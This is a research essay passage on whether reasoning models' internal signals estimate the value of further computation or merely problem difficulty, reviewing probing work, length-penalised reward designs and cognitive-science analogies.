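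Yetman does not require the possibility of error. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways works perfectly for a driver who uses only highways, and someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Success therefore depends on both whether a representation is accurate and how a system uses it.

This disagreement matters for reasoning models because we can describe the same mistake in two ways. Suppose a signal is high on a hopeless problem and the model writes 8,000 useless tokens. If the signal represents the value of computation, it is wrong. If it represents difficulty, it is right, and the mistake is that the model thinks longer whenever a problem is hard. One could test this by training the model to give up on such problems. If the signal then fell, that would suggest it represents value. If it stayed high but no longer made the model write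 more, difficulty would be the better description.

### How well the premises hold up

There is plenty of evidence that activations carry information about expected success, but much less that they carry it in the same form across subjects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this uniformity and lists it, with accuracy, coherence and use, as a standard for saying that a model has beliefs. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to trivia questions isn't uniform, because it was barely better than chance on mathematical word problems. A model may still have a separate signal for each kind of problem.

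A further test is whether the model's estimates are coherent. For example, the estimated gain from continuing should never exceed 1 minus the estimated probability that the current answer is correct. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the signal estimates the value of computation, because, according to the paper, many structures inside a model are likely to be roughly coherent.

The claim that this information affects reasoning length is less well supported. Steering along a difficulty direction changes the length, but this doesn't show that the model's own estimate normally does.

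A program attached to a model may also use information that the model wouldn't use alone. In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) added a controller with 582 parameters to frozen language models. After each step of reasoning, the controller reads four numbers that summarise the model's internal state, including how much the state has changed and how uncertain the model is about its next token, then decides which earlier steps the model should see and whether to stop. The researchers trained the controller separately to make these decisions, although the paper calls the reasoning "endogenous". The result shows that the model and controller together use the information, but it doesn't show that the model would do so without the controller.

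The premise about training is the weakest one for the models in most probing studies. Many of them learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and that training didn't reward using fewer tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but usually doesn't penalize token use either.

Reinforcement learning can even favour long wrong answers by accident. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a bias that earlier researchers found in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all of its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens. This bias may be one reason why models write so much when they fail.

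### A shortcut can still be an estimate

If training rewarded worthwhile computation, a signal that depends on difficulty alone could still be an estimate of the value of computation. An explicit estimate would work out the probability of a correct answer now and after more reasoning, then weigh the improvement against the extra computation. An amortised estimate skips these steps. Similarly, an emergency doctor may decide in seconds who should be treated first, without calculating each patient's prospects with and without treatment, because the doctor has learned which signs mean that treatment will help.

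Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, argue that people do something similar when they decide how much mental effort to make. Calculating the value of effort can take too long, for example when someone has to suppress a reflex. They propose that people instead learn to predict this value from features of the situation. In simplified form, the learned value is

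$$\mathrm{LVOC}(s,c) = \sum_k w_k f_k(s,c) - \mathrm{cost}(s,c),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $c$ is a possible mental effort, $f_k$ are the features and $w_k$ are weights learned from experience. This model explained the results of five experiments on attention and self-control better than two simpler learning rules did.

A language model might encode only a problem's difficulty, and not how much it would gain from reasoning. Suppose it meets just two kinds of problem, and reasoning raises its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.97 on the easy ones and from 0.40 to 0.75 on the hard ones. Difficulty then determines the gain exactly, so the model would do just as well if it learned to think longer about hard problems without calculating the gain. Yetman makes a similar point about vision. Neurons in an early visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the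 brain processes their activity as information about objects.

Mistakes don't refute this reply either, because learned estimates of value can be wrong. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* (Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues, 2021), participants saw the names of colours printed in other colours and could either read the word or name the colour of the print, which is harder. They first learned that certain colours and certain words each meant that naming the colour would earn points. Then one of these colours was combined with one of these words, and reading was rewarded instead. Participants named the colour too often, doing the harder task for no reward, and did so more when they had more experience of the separate features. A model that thinks for too long about a hopeless problem could be making a similar mistake.

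So a signal can depend entirely on difficulty and still estimate the value of computation, provided that it was a proxy for the gain from computation on the problems that shaped it. After a disaster, doctors may treat less severely injured patients whom they can save before patients whom they can't. A ranking by severity alone would put the hopeless patients first. Similarly, an estimate of the value of computation should fall again when problems become too hard for the model ever to solve, so a signal that keeps rising on those problems behaves like a measure of difficulty.

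Neuroscientists have had the same trouble separating difficulty from value. In one experiment, people chose between accepting a gamble and searching for a better one. Some researchers thought activity in the anterior cingulate cortex represented the value of searching. Others thought it represented how hard the choice was, meaning how close the two options were in value. When searching is the worse option, increasing its value also makes the choice harder, so both accounts predict more activity. Their predictions differ only when searching is the better option, because increasing its value then makes the choice easier.

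In a later experiment with a wider range of values, activity rose steadily with difficulty but not with the value of searching, according to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025). *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* (2016) objects that participants in an experiment of this kind were often inaccurate and reluctant to search even when searching was better. It recommends training participants properly and sampling both options' values evenly. Studies of language models similarly need enough hopeless problems and enough hard but solvable ones to distinguish difficulty from value.

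### Models rewarded for worthwhile reasoning

Some researchers have made the premise about training true on purpose. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters using the reward

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $z$ is the reasoning and $l(z)$ is its length. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning increases the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and $\gamma$ sets the cost of each token. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it further on those with above-average rewards for that question.

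They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that trains on reasoning of any length that reaches the correct answer. The new reward cut the number of tokens by 23 and 32 per cent, with similar or slightly better accuracy. The next table shows average reasoning length on "easy" questions, which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and on "hard" ones, which it could not.

| Model | Training | Hard | Easy | Easy shorter by |
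|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reward with token cost | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| 8 billion parameters | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| 8 billion parameters | Reward with token cost | 139 | 89 | 36% |

Only the smaller model became more selective; the larger one shortened its reasoning by about the same proportion on both kinds of question. The hard group also mixes questions that reasoning can solve with questions that the model gets wrong with or without it, so these lengths don't show whether the model distinguishes between them. Questions outside the training data provide somewhat better evidence. On those, the smaller model shortened its reasoning less for subjects that need several steps, such as physics, than for subjects that mostly need factual recall.

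Training with this reward doesn't require a model to encode the gain, even though the gain is in the formula. The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four pieces of reasoning about a question, so it doesn't affect which ones have above-average rewards. The model can learn what kind of reasoning to prefer for each question without learning how much better that reasoning is than answering immediately.

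Because of the logarithm, this reward also differs from the value of computation as measured by correctness. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 counts about four times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. A model trained this way could therefore learn to spend many tokens on questions it will almost certainly still get wrong.

Kassenaar and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long". During training, NoThink answers counted as wrong if they took more than 1,024 tokens, and Short answers if they took more than 3,000. A correct Long answer always earned a reward of 1. The reward for a correct NoThink or Short answer started above 1 but fell with every token. Wrong answers earned 0.

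On MATH problems, the model learned to use NoThink mostly at the easiest level and Long mostly at the hardest. It used 41 per cent fewer tokens than the original model, and its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 79.6 for the original. These choices were better than chance, since choosing at random between a model trained only on Short answers and one trained only on Long answers would give about 75 per cent accuracy for the same number of tokens.

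An earlier attempt on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, suggests that differences in difficulty aren't enough for a model to learn this choice. The puzzles had two levels of difficulty, but correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both, and more tokens didn't help with the puzzles the model failed. With only Short and Long to choose from, the model settled on a single mode within 50 training steps. Kassenaar and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the choice only if longer reasoning helps on some problems. This is plausible, but the Short and Long answers also ended up about equally long, which alone could have prevented learning.

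Results on other problems suggest that the final model didn't estimate the gain very well. The table compares the final model with the model trained only on Long answers.

| Test problems | Long only | Free choice of mode | Points lost per 1,000 tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7%; 1,665 tokens | 78.1%; 459 tokens | 4.6 |
| MATH | 80.2%; 4,507 tokens | 78.2%; 2,810 tokens | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 26.4%; 11,881 tokens | 24.9%; 10,716 tokens | 1.2 |

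A model that allocated tokens by their value would cut the least useful ones first. On GSM8K, however, the reasoning this model cut was about four times as useful per token as the reasoning it cut on the other sets. Perhaps the word problems looked easy, so the model answered quickly even though more reasoning would often have helped.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, built difficulty into the reward itself. They first measured how often a reference model solved each question and how many tokens it used. When the model being trained answered correctly after thinking, it earned a bonus multiplied by

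$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T\alpha}{\tau}\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of its response, $\tau$ is the reference model's average length and $\alpha$ is approximately 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. Suppose a correct response grows from the average length to twice that length. The multiplier falls from 0.44 to 0.20 if the reference model solves the question nine times in ten, but only from 0.91 to 0.84 if it solves it one time in ten.

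The trained model solved 56 per cent of AIME 2024 problems within three attempts, compared with 46 per cent before training, and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. But the reward penalised tokens less on difficult questions, so if the model uses more tokens on them, that is not evidence that it learned on its own where tokens are valuable.

Neither Shim and colleagues nor Kassenaar and colleagues penalised length in wrong answers. On a problem that the model never solves, 500 tokens and 15,000 tokens earn the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to give up from these rewards. The value of computation includes a penalty for tokens whether or not the answer is correct. The reward used by De Sabbata and colleagues also includes this penalty, so it should train a model more strongly to separate hopeless problems from repairable ones.

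All three studies measured what models wrote and whether their answers were correct, so they don't show what the activations encode. The model with three modes would be particularly easy to study. Its first token sets the mode, so the activations just before that token must contain whatever determines the mode. Probes and ablation could test whether that information represents difficulty, expected length or the gain from longer reasoning.

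*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides more complete evidence about a different ability, models' detection of concepts that researchers have added to their activations. It traced this ability to particular internal features and compared versions of a model from different stages of training to find when the ability appeared. A similar comparison could show whether rewarding worthwhile reasoning creates a new signal or only connects an existing difficulty signal to reasoning length.

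### Changing only the price of tokens

When the price of tokens rises, an estimate of the value of computation should fall, but an estimate of difficulty should not change. If the signal stayed the same but the model stopped earlier, the signal could still be an estimate of the gain from computation, with the cost accounted for separately, as in the formula from Lieder and colleagues. If neither the signal nor the model's behaviour changed, the model would have at most a fixed behaviour that suited the old price.

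Kassenaar and colleagues came close to running this test. After 60 of the 90 training steps, they removed the higher rewards for brief answers and the discount for each token, so every correct answer within its limit earned 1. A model trained only on NoThink answers got 75.7 per cent of GSM8K problems right with an average of 336 tokens. Under the original rewards, a correct answer of that length earned about 1.23, so NoThink had a higher expected reward than Long (about 0.93 compared with 0.84) despite its lower accuracy. Under the new rewards, NoThink's expected reward fell to 0.76 and Long's stayed at 0.84, but the final model still answered GSM8K problems in an average of 459 tokens.

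This looks like a habit that suited the old penalty on computation, but the evidence is weak. The model had only 30 more training steps, all on MATH problems, and for most of those steps another part of the training encouraged it to use the three modes equally. Training also gave it no incentive to change on problems that it solved equally well in any mode. The prompt didn't mention the new penalty, so the model could adapt only through training.

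De Sabbata and colleagues used a single penalty for computation, so their experiments can't show whether a model would adjust to a new one. A better experiment would state the penalty in the prompt, train the model with many different penalties, and record its activations on the same problems with penalties it hadn't seen.

### Choosing computations and having goals

This question also matters for AI systems that are meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. A system that selects its own computations by their expected benefit is already choosing options for what they will achieve. Lieder and colleagues describe this as the same type of decision problem that a rat faces in finding its way through a maze. The actions are internal, such as directing attention, and the states include beliefs about the world and about the system itself. The reward is the usefulness of the outcome minus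 a penalty for the computation used. The best choice takes later computations into account, so a system that solved this problem well would be planning its own thinking.

A system can choose computations without having goals in the world. In the theory from Lieder and colleagues, a computation's usefulness depends on the results of a person's actions, but for a predictor it could depend only on the accuracy of the answer. For example, a program that calculates the area under a curve may take more measurements where its estimate is least certain. It chooses computations by their expected benefit but has no preferences about the world outside the calculation.

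The kind of estimate also affects how much choice is involved. A model that has learned to write more about harder questions may do so without ever comparing its options. One that explicitly estimated the results of several possible computations and planned a sequence of them would be much closer to an agent.

Choosing computations is harder to separate from acting in the world when a model can use tools. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest extending their reward to models that act in digital environments by adding a penalty for using other programs. Running a program can improve a prediction, but it can also change something outside the model. If the reward depended only on accuracy and the amount of computation, it would not discourage harmful side effects, even if the model ran programs only to make better predictions.
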